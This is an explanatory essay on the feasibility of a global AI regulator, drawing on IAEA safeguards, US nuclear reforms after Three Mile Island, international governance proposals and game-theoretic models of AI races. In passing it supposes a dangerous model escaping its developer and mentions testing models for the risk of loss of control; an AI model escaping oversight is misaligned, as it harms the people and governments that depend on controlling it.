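# Is a global AI regulator feasible, and what do nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island suggest for AI oversight?

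## What a global AI regulator would be, and how nuclear oversight is divided

A global AI regulator would be an international body with authority to set binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence, check whether companies and governments comply, and penalize those that do not. No such body exists. People who want one often look to nuclear technology for a precedent. They usually mean either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries do not turn nuclear fuel into bombs, or the way the United States tightened its oversight of nuclear power plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. These are separate systems with different jobs and different people in charge, though they are easily confused under the label "nuclear oversight".

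### What makes a body a regulator

People use the word "regulator" loosely. Here it means a body that can set rules, issue licences, inspect, investigate accidents and punish violations. Four of these powers come from Article 7 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on civil nuclear power plants. The article requires each member country to set safety requirements, ban running a plant without a licence, inspect the plants, and enforce the rules, if necessary by suspending or revoking a licence. Accident investigation is included because a regulator that cannot find out why something failed will struggle to write a better rule.

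*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sketches how a national government might apply most of these powers to AI companies. A company would notify the government before training a very large model. Later, it might also have to submit a safety case and wait for approval before starting. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and builders and operators of nuclear plants already have to produce them. Auditors would visit data centres, outside testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could hold back its release. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips it needs.

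Most international bodies have few or none of these powers. A scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses the evidence and reports what experts agree on. A forum brings governments together to compare policies and perhaps sign a declaration. A standard-setter, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes technical rules and depends on others to adopt them. Some standard-setters, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also monitor whether countries have adopted their standards as national regulations. A full regulator, by contrast, has binding rules, the right to check compliance, and some way to penalize breaches.

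Many proposals for global AI governance fall well short of a regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions: an expert commission, a governance organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Only the governance organisation comes close to being a regulator. A larger survey by Maas and Villalobos, summarised in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sorted 47 proposals by seven functions, one of which is enforcing standards or restrictions.

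No international AI body can inspect a company, investigate an accident or punish a breach. When Ho and colleagues listed international efforts in 2023, they found several groups working on consensus, such as the OECD and the G7. They listed ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission for standards, and export controls on chips for control of inputs. They listed nothing for monitoring compliance, and there is still nothing to list. The European Union does enforce its AI Act across its member states, but it is a regional bloc regulating its own market.

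In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations advisory body on AI recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue and an exchange where standards organisations could compare their work. It proposed that the UN act only as a forum on standards for the time being, and it left monitoring and verification to "an eventual agency".

The most likely near-term arrangement may have no central body. Scholars call this a regime complex, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines as a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one issue and have no hierarchy among them. A regime complex can still include real regulators, as long as they are national.

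### Frontier AI, compute and the small number of companies

Proposals for a global AI regulator usually cover only the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the companies that build them. A regulator would distinguish these models from others by their compute, the computing power used to train or run them. Compute is counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

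OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, with about 2×10²¹ operations and GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. In 2024, Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Such a training run would need a data centre with tens of millions of top-grade chips, about 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people uses, and an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few organisations can spend that much, so Belfield concludes that international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies.

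Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three firms worldwide. By comparison, each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. A few countries host these chip firms and the big cloud computing companies, which is why the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were able to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

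Compute also appeals to governments because they can count it before a project begins and use a threshold number of operations to decide which projects to examine. They would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

Belfield grants that this argument loses much of its force if more compute stops producing better models, if algorithms improve a great deal, or if companies learn to spread training over many sites. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. The most advanced models can remain limited to a few developers while any particular ability, including a dangerous one, spreads to many.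 A regulator that watched only the largest projects would see such an ability when it first appeared but could easily miss it in later, cheaper models.

### Weapons inspectors and reactor regulators

The IAEA is best known for safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks. In its brochure, the agency describes their "exclusive purpose" as verifying that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and compares the work to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the country has reported, then check that the material is physically there. They also take dust samples, study satellite images and review footage from cameras at the sites. A core group of just over 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and the agency is legally required to apply safeguards for 190 states.

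A safeguards inspector's job is to check that all the uranium is present and correctly recorded. The inspector can complete that job even if the plant's valves are faulty and its operators are badly trained.

The IAEA has little power to punish. Under Article XII of its statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The board calls on the country to remedy the breach and informs the other members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply, the board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency or its members supplied, and the agency can suspend the country's membership privileges. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that harsher measures, such as sanctions, are up to the Security Council and individual governments. The agency also depends on countries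 agreeing to inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an AI counterpart would face similar constraints.

The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states can also choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, are both among the five, so an AI regulator that closely copied nuclear safeguards would apply more lenient rules to the countries that matter most for AI.

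Nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, works differently. The IAEA writes safety standards, but under its statute they apply only to its own operations, to projects that use its materials or help, and to countries that ask. Within those projects, the agency has strong rights on paper. It can examine a reactor's design, require safety measures and send in inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". A country that builds its reactors without the agency's help does not have to accept any of this.

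For everyone else, the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety, as the members of the 1994 convention reaffirmed in its preamble. Jankowitsch and Flakus, two IAEA staff members, described the safe use of nuclear energy at the time as "essentially a national responsibility". Each country must keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power and make the licence holder, usually the plant's operator, primarily responsible for safety.

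The international part of the IAEA convention consists of reports and meetings. At least every three years, members submit reports on what they have done and question one another about them in confidential debates, but nobody at these meetings can close another country's reactor. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they consult each other.

The US national regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects reactors. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a combination of equipment failures, design problems and operator mistakes. It was the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, but the small release of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

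The response to Three Mile Island was almost entirely domestic. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists the main changes, including stricter equipment requirements, better operator training, at least two resident inspectors for every plant, and a separate enforcement office. The companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, a form of industry self-regulation. Only one item on the NRC's list involves other countries, and it is about sharing safety knowledge with them.

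### Two different models for AI

The slogan "an IAEA for AI" confuses the role of the international agency with that of national regulators. The best-known version comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's leaders at the time, wrote that the most advanced projects would probably need "something like an IAEA". They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. For reactors, national regulators do almost all of that work. The three were in effect proposing an international NRC, which nuclear power has never had.

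According to Wasil, proposals for an IAEA for AI generally mean a body that would ensure safe development, set and monitor safety standards, and share the benefits of AI. Some would also have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium, which is the only one of these functions that resembles the IAEA's safeguards.

An AI inspectorate modelled closely on nuclear safeguards would therefore only count chips, visit data centres and look for training projects that a country had promised not to run. This is verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The inspectorate could confirm that a declared model was the only one in the building. Other bodies would be responsible for judging whether the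 company had built that model well and would notice if it began to misbehave.

Three Mile Island bears on the neglected matter of how a company trains its operators, reports small failures, and answers to an inspector who is on site every day. Its lessons apply to a national AI regulator or an industry body like INPO. Applying them could make AI much safer in one country without bringing a global regulator any closer.

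Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, also puts international institutions and domestic safety regulation in separate categories. Most of the writers who discuss the IAEA model stress its limits, while the newer work on domestic regulation is fairly optimistic that proven methods can be applied to AI with some adaptation. That optimism about domestic methods is not evidence that the international model would work.

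Some designs connect the two levels. In Belfield's plan, national regulators would oversee the companies, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A separate agreement would bar any country without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. The countries that control the chip supply would impose this penalty, so the agency would need no power to punish. Similarly, in aviation, governments refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification. Whether such an agency counts as a global regulator depends on how firmly its members bind themselves to act on its findings. The plan would require less of governments than OpenAI's version, because foreign inspectors would mostly assess national regulators.

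### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody can test any of this by experiment, because there is only one international system. Researchers cannot compare it with one in which governments founded an AI regulator in 2023 or the reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water. In Hatz's review, Toby Ord notes that nuclear history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a sample of one.

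The remaining evidence includes theoretical arguments about what governments and companies have reason to do, the record of the IAEA and similar bodies, and engineering studies of ways to check how data centres use their chips. It also includes what governments and AI companies have signed and what they have refused to sign. The nuclear evidence consists of accident investigations, decades of figures on plant performance, and data on public opinion and costs. Reports of AI security incidents and comparisons with other dangerous industries add a little more.

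Some of this evidence is strong but narrow. An engineering test can show that a device detects a hidden training run, but not that the American or Chinese government would allow its installation. Performance figures can show that American reactors ran more safely after 1979, but the NRC, INPO and the plants' owners were all changing their practices in the same years, so the figures alone cannot show whose changes were responsible.

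## The theoretical case for an international regulator

The case for an international regulator rests on three premises. Advanced AI can harm people in countries that have no authority over its developers. Companies can move to countries with lax rules, or governments can keep rules lax to help their own companies. Governments may also race to develop AI even if they would all prefer caution, because each fears that the others will race.

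### Harm that crosses borders

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can send over the internet or carry on a storage drive. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that someone could use a model to design a chemical or biological agent in one country and release it in another. Scammers can use AI to reach victims anywhere. Ho and colleagues therefore suspect that national rules may fail to protect even the countries that adopt them.

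Cross-border harm alone is not enough reason to create an international regulator. Fallout from a reactor accident can cross borders, yet governments have kept reactor safety under national control. Ho and colleagues add two conditions. The dangers have to be global in scale, and countries have to be unable to protect themselves with their own technical defences. If a country could secure its power grid against AI-written malware, it would have less reason to care how other governments regulate the models that write such malware.

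Trager and colleagues want common rules mainly for threats to public safety, where they think governments' interests overlap. They would let each country set its own rules on matters where societies disagree, such as privacy.

### Would developers move to lax countries?

Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with weak rules much as tax havens attract money. Moving the training of the largest models to a haven would be hard, because the developer would have to build an enormous data centre there and keep buying new chips from suppliers in a handful of countries, whose governments could forbid the sale. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a stolen or openly released model could operate in a haven without much trouble.

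Governments can also undercut one another even if no company relocates. If ministers think light regulation will give their companies an advantage, they may weaken existing rules or never adopt any, and other governments may follow. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

Countries have room to undercut one another's AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had provisions in all four areas of governance it examined. But they had not converged on binding duties for the companies that build general-purpose models, and the agencies with enforcement powers were generally not the ones responsible for AI. These findings do not show that developers are moving to such places, or that governments left the gaps on purpose. A country with no frontier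 developer may have seen no need for rules about building frontier models.

Strict rules can also spread. Companies that must follow them have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad, so that their competitors bear the same costs. Trager and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which American industry probably supported partly for this reason.

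### Why governments that prefer caution might race

Suppose two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers below show how much each state values each outcome.

| | State B is careful | State B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **State A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 8 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and so does B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful does not help, because each state would gain 3 by breaking it if the other kept it.

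If a regulator imposes a penalty of 10 on any state it catches going fast, and catches cheating with probability *p*, a state that cheats on a careful rival can expect 8 − 10*p*, against 5 for keeping its word. Mutual restraint is stable only if 8 − 10*p* is less than 5, which requires the regulator to detect cheating more than 30% of the time. Whether inspectors could detect cheating that often is a technical question.

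The regulator does not have to be perfect, then, but the detection rate it needs depends on how much a state gains by cheating. That rate must exceed the gain divided by the penalty, here 3 divided by 10, or 30%. If the lone fast state got 11 instead of 8, the regulator would have to catch more than 60% of cheats. If that state got 20, the gain would exceed the penalty and even certain detection would not deter it. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world may see the payoff as that large. False accusations also raise the required rate. With the original payoff of 8, a regulator that wrongly penalised careful states 10% of the time would have to catch more than 40% of cheats.

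Weak enforcement could leave a cautious state worse off than no enforcement. When the detection rate is between 10% and 30%, a state still gains by racing if its rival holds back, but no longer gains if its rival races too. In the stable outcomes, one state therefore races and the other holds back. The state that holds back gets a payoff of 1, compared with 2 if there were no regulator.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of a race between two states or blocs, in which the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. It concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

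### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The example produces a race because of the numbers in the table, and researchers disagree about the real numbers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses alone falls behind, so every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out accidents that hurt the country that caused them, which helps explain why racing looks attractive.

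*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is very risky even for the winner, and it values being the only racer at 3 and mutual restraint at 5. If 3 replaces the 8 in the table above, a state no longer gains by going fast when its rival is careful. It is then stable for both states to be careful, but it is also stable for both to go fast, because a state that is careful alone still gets 1 instead of 2. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan.

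In a stag hunt, each state wants to be careful as long as it expects the other to be. With these numbers, a state should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be is better than one in three. A regulator could then help a lot just by showing each state that the other was keeping its word, and the penalty would matter much less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also appeals to self-interest, which it gives as a reason for countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

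*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that racing is the only stable outcome under its stronger assumptions, even though restraint would be better for everyone. Under its weaker assumptions, racing is still stable, but other outcomes may be too.

Different parts of AI governance may also pose different strategic problems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in game-theoretic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem. In a pure coordination problem, nobody gains by breaking an agreement once others follow it. An international body might therefore set common testing standards long before it could stop a race.

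The table also covers only a single choice by each state. If the states faced the same choice every year and could see what the other had done, each could threaten to race forever once the other raced. With the original numbers, that threat is enough to keep both careful, provided each values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. The threat fails if a single year's lead could decide the contest permanently.

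### An organisation that sets standards

Three of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues propose could not compel anyone to do anything. One of these three, a partnership to spread access to AI, could still encourage countries to regulate by reserving its models for those that agree to.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set the rules. In the mildest version, countries would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger organisation would audit national regulators, and the strongest would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, partly because governments will fear that inspectors might expose state secrets. They also warn that international standard-setting is usually slow, and that a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

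They think it may be important for the rules to cover every country, especially those with frontier developers. A club of like-minded governments could decide faster but might find it harder to bring in the others later. Members could pressure outsiders by restricting imports of their AI or their access to computing power. Some countries might comply without joining. Many already follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) because they consider it in their own interest.

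This design can do little about a powerful state that refuses to accept it. Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult. They hope the great powers will come to see safety as a shared interest, and suggest a regime for smaller rivalries might be feasible in the meantime.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues give the job of punishment to the members. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, while national regulators dealt with the companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that met the international standards and the capacity to enforce them. In the version they sketch, it would have to license three things:

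- models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, which is a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4
- the companies that train large models
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 top-grade chips

Members would then ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits countries and cannot punish them, but ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from those that fall short.

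The worked example takes the penalty of 10 as given, but imposing sanctions costs governments money, and each would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that did not impose them on outsiders would risk losing its own certification and facing the restrictions itself. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

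The organisation would be open to all countries, though a smaller group could start it. It would offer to monitor companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator. To attract the leading AI countries, it might reserve seats for them on its board, as the IAEA does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

A state that refused to join would lose access to the members' markets and perhaps to their chips. That threat would worry a small exporter more than the United States, whose own market would supply much of the pressure on everyone else. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement. They also think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear weapons, where the countries that had the bomb all wanted to stop others from getting it.

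The plan also covers only civilian AI. A government could race to develop AI in a military laboratory without breaking any rule, even though rivalry between governments is the main reason to expect a race. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies lead the field, and that waiting for arms control would delay regulation that is possible now.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation and finance as precedents. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The FATF figures suggest that countries will adopt outside standards when access to markets depends on it, although they caution that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. The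 accident figures are weaker evidence, because aircraft improved greatly over the same 75 years. Software is harder to stop at a border than a ship or a plane, and Trager and colleagues admit that trade controls would have to adapt.

### Controlling the chips

The international agency Belfield proposes would start by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then try remote monitoring of data centres and, much later, inspections of randomly chosen chips. Belfield does not expect this to happen quickly, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

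The pressure to comply would come from the separate agreement to withhold advanced chips, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement. It would copy Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Only a few chip producers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers could not easily protect themselves by stockpiling, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years.

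Belfield expects the members to be American allies, probably without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls and the risk of espionage. China would still be denied advanced chips, but Belfield argues that the agreement would improve on those controls by giving China a way to regain access if it proved that it complied. This is important in the worked example because denying a country chips gives it a reason to be careful only if being careful would let it buy them.

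The plan includes no good way to deal with an American refusal. The allies make essential parts of the chips and could in principle withhold them, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian producers would defy the country they rely on for defence. The state in charge of enforcing the agreement would be one of the two most likely to race, and the other would probably be outside it.

Belfield's fourth proposed institution, after national regulation, the agency and the chip agreement, is a joint project to train frontier models. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would fund it together, in an arrangement resembling the F-35 fighter programme. The project would get the newest chips first and could eventually absorb the companies' own frontier work. That would end the race among its members but not the race with China, which Belfield would exclude because of the risk of espionage.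 The project could try to reassure China by sharing edited risk assessments and accepting monitoring like that in arms control treaties.

### Concentrated power and capture

An institution strong enough to restrain the leading AI developers could also abuse its power. This worry applies most to Belfield's joint project, which might replace the allies' roughly four frontier efforts with one. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further and might discourage different approaches to building AI, and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. The reply is that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies, and that a project involving several democracies would be harder to misuse than one run by a single company or government.

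But Belfield also expects the American government to make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but an ally that left could lose access to the most advanced models. Allies would be a real check only if they were willing to risk losing that access.

Another danger is regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The risk is especially high in AI because a few companies employ most of the people with the expertise to write the standards. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped Ho write one of these designs, and two people from Microsoft helped Trager write another. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to technical experts and civil society. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainably harvested wood and divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

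States could misuse the organisation too, for instance by sending inspectors to learn a rival's secrets. Trager and colleagues would have national governments inspect their own leading companies, so that foreign officials saw less. The international body would then have to rely on national regulators, some of which might be protecting those companies.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* offers a longer list of safeguards. The organisation would license the online interfaces through which customers use powerful models, and could revoke a licence if the holder broke its principles. Bayer expressly does not propose a single global regulator. The organisation would publish its decisions and audit results, rotate its seats and hear appeals. Companies could not define the categories of risk by themselves, and states could veto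 basic standards but not technical enforcement.

Even with these safeguards, powerful states are unlikely to join unless they have a large say in the rules, which would let them weaken any rule that constrained them. For example, a veto over basic standards could keep a reluctant government involved but also let it block the standard it most needed to follow.

### What the payoffs leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs of 5, 8, 1 and 2 in the table. A government's view of them depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how much it expects to gain from a lead. Officials in the same government can disagree about both, and an accident or an election could change the government's view. The table also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies set much of the pace of AI development. Finally, it assumes that somebody could impose a penalty of 10 on the United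 States or China.

If the two countries are racing, they could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because both going fast is stable in each game. An observer could tell the games apart only if one government had good evidence that the other was holding back. That government would then hold back too in a stag hunt, but speed up in a prisoner's dilemma.

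## The case that no global regulator is needed

Arguments against a global AI regulator often mix four claims:

- Existing law can deal with AI, and its dangers are smaller than people fear.
- National regulators are enough, because few countries host frontier developers.
- Existing international bodies can share whatever work is left.
- A global regulator would do harm, by fixing bad rules in place or blocking useful technology.

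These claims do not depend on one another. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can still believe national regulators are the right people to deal with it.

All four are also separate from the objection that governments would never manage to create a global regulator. An article in The Conversation calls an intergovernmental body the most obvious way to manage AI's risks, but says one is unlikely soon because the major powers are rivals, they disagree about what the body would do, and nobody knows how to fit private companies into an organisation of states. It also points to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which cannot function because the United States refuses to endorse new judges. These obstacles are good evidence that governments might not cooperate on AI, but they don't show whether the world would be safe without that cooperation.

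### Is existing law enough?

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can handle any threat from AI. Lind thinks regulating AI as a single technology is a mistake, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. On this view, medical regulators should judge medical AI and financial regulators should judge AI that makes loans.

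Lind cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who seldom agree. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government could look for bad AI using the existing criminal and civil justice system. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But she only partly supports Lind's position, because she added that the government should pursue new efforts alongside the existing laws.

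Existing law has the advantage that nobody has to negotiate it, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a model built in one country injures people in another, the victims' courts may be unable to make the developer pay.

General-purpose models also fit badly into Lind's division by sector. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Hospitals, banks and power companies all run that software, but none of their regulators is responsible for testing such a model before release.

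David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, objects to any new agency, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks predicts models would have to wait for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Sacks also suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers compete despite safety rules, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

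Sacks is arguing against a national agency. Global rules that bound the United States and China equally would not handicap the United States relative to China. His point about China therefore counts against a global regulator only on the prediction that China would refuse the rules or cheat.

The claim that existing law is enough would fail if AI caused a disaster and courts found that no law applied, or that no defendant could pay. It would gain support if prosecutors and plaintiffs got companies to fix dangerous models before anyone was hurt.

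### Are national regulators enough?

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so two governments could in principle regulate most frontier AI without creating an international body. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* how the American government might do its part. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his proposal, an outside body would test each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for the risk that people would lose control of it, and for its ability to automate AI research, which could worsen the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the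 government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The developer would also need to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition, adopt compatible safety rules, and share chips with one another while denying them to adversaries, but each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei also thinks tougher measures may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems start to resemble nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. The aviation model is therefore a proposal for present dangers, and Amodei leaves open what should follow it.

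Aviation is also an odd example of national regulation being enough, because national agencies work within standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A purely national system would lack these shared standards, which protect people from poor regulation in other countries.

The European Union already has some of the powers that Amodei wants for the American government. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, a report by The Next Web from that month. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by then, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. At that rate, the maximum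 fine would be nearly $2 billion.

These powers would help if the United States declined to regulate, because American companies want to sell to Europeans. But a company could still train a dangerous model at home, use it internally and sell it outside Europe. If the model escaped or a thief stole it, Europeans could be among the victims.

Banning a model can also harm the country that bans it. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government, partly in response, was assessing how losing American models would affect its economy and security. A government that fears losing access to a model will be reluctant to ban it.

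American AI regulation is unsettled. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its main requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

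In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

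In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence, which could lead them to compete for business by offering the least demanding audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm from releasing it. The draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

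Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals. But in June, Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, and the company called for standards for them. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

China has binding rules on AI, but Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describe them as mainly a means of controlling information. A rule against subversive chatbot answers does little to stop a model from helping someone make a virus.

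The case for relying on national regulators would be much stronger if both countries tested models before release and each had blocked one that failed. It would no longer hold if a model did serious damage abroad after its home country had approved it or never examined it, and the victims' governments could not have prevented the damage.

### When trust could replace enforcement

Even with good regulators, the United States and China might loosen their rules to get ahead of each other. In the two-state example, a state that went fast while the other was careful got 8, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. If that state gets only 4 and the other payoffs stay the same (5 each if both are careful, 2 each if both go fast, and 1 for being careful alone), the game is a stag hunt.

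| | Lone fast state gets 8 | Lone fast state gets 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best reply to a careful rival** | Fast | Careful |
| **Best reply to a fast rival** | Fast | Fast |
| **Stable outcomes** | Both fast | Both careful, or both fast |
| **What could keep both careful in a single round** | An expected penalty above 3 | Enough confidence in the other state |

Let *q* be the probability, as state A sees it, that state B will be careful. A's expected payoff is 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from being careful and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from going fast, so being careful is better for A when *q* is more than one half.

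Information alone, without any threat, can now change what A does. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is careful, A will go fast. Suppose monitors would catch a fast state half the time and would never accuse a careful one. If they find nothing, A's estimate rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%, and A does better by being careful. When a lone fast state gets 8, the same news does not change A's choice.

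Monitoring has to be much better if the states trust each other very little at the start. If A initially saw only a 10% chance that the other state was careful, monitors would have to catch about 89% of fast states for a clean report to persuade A to be careful.

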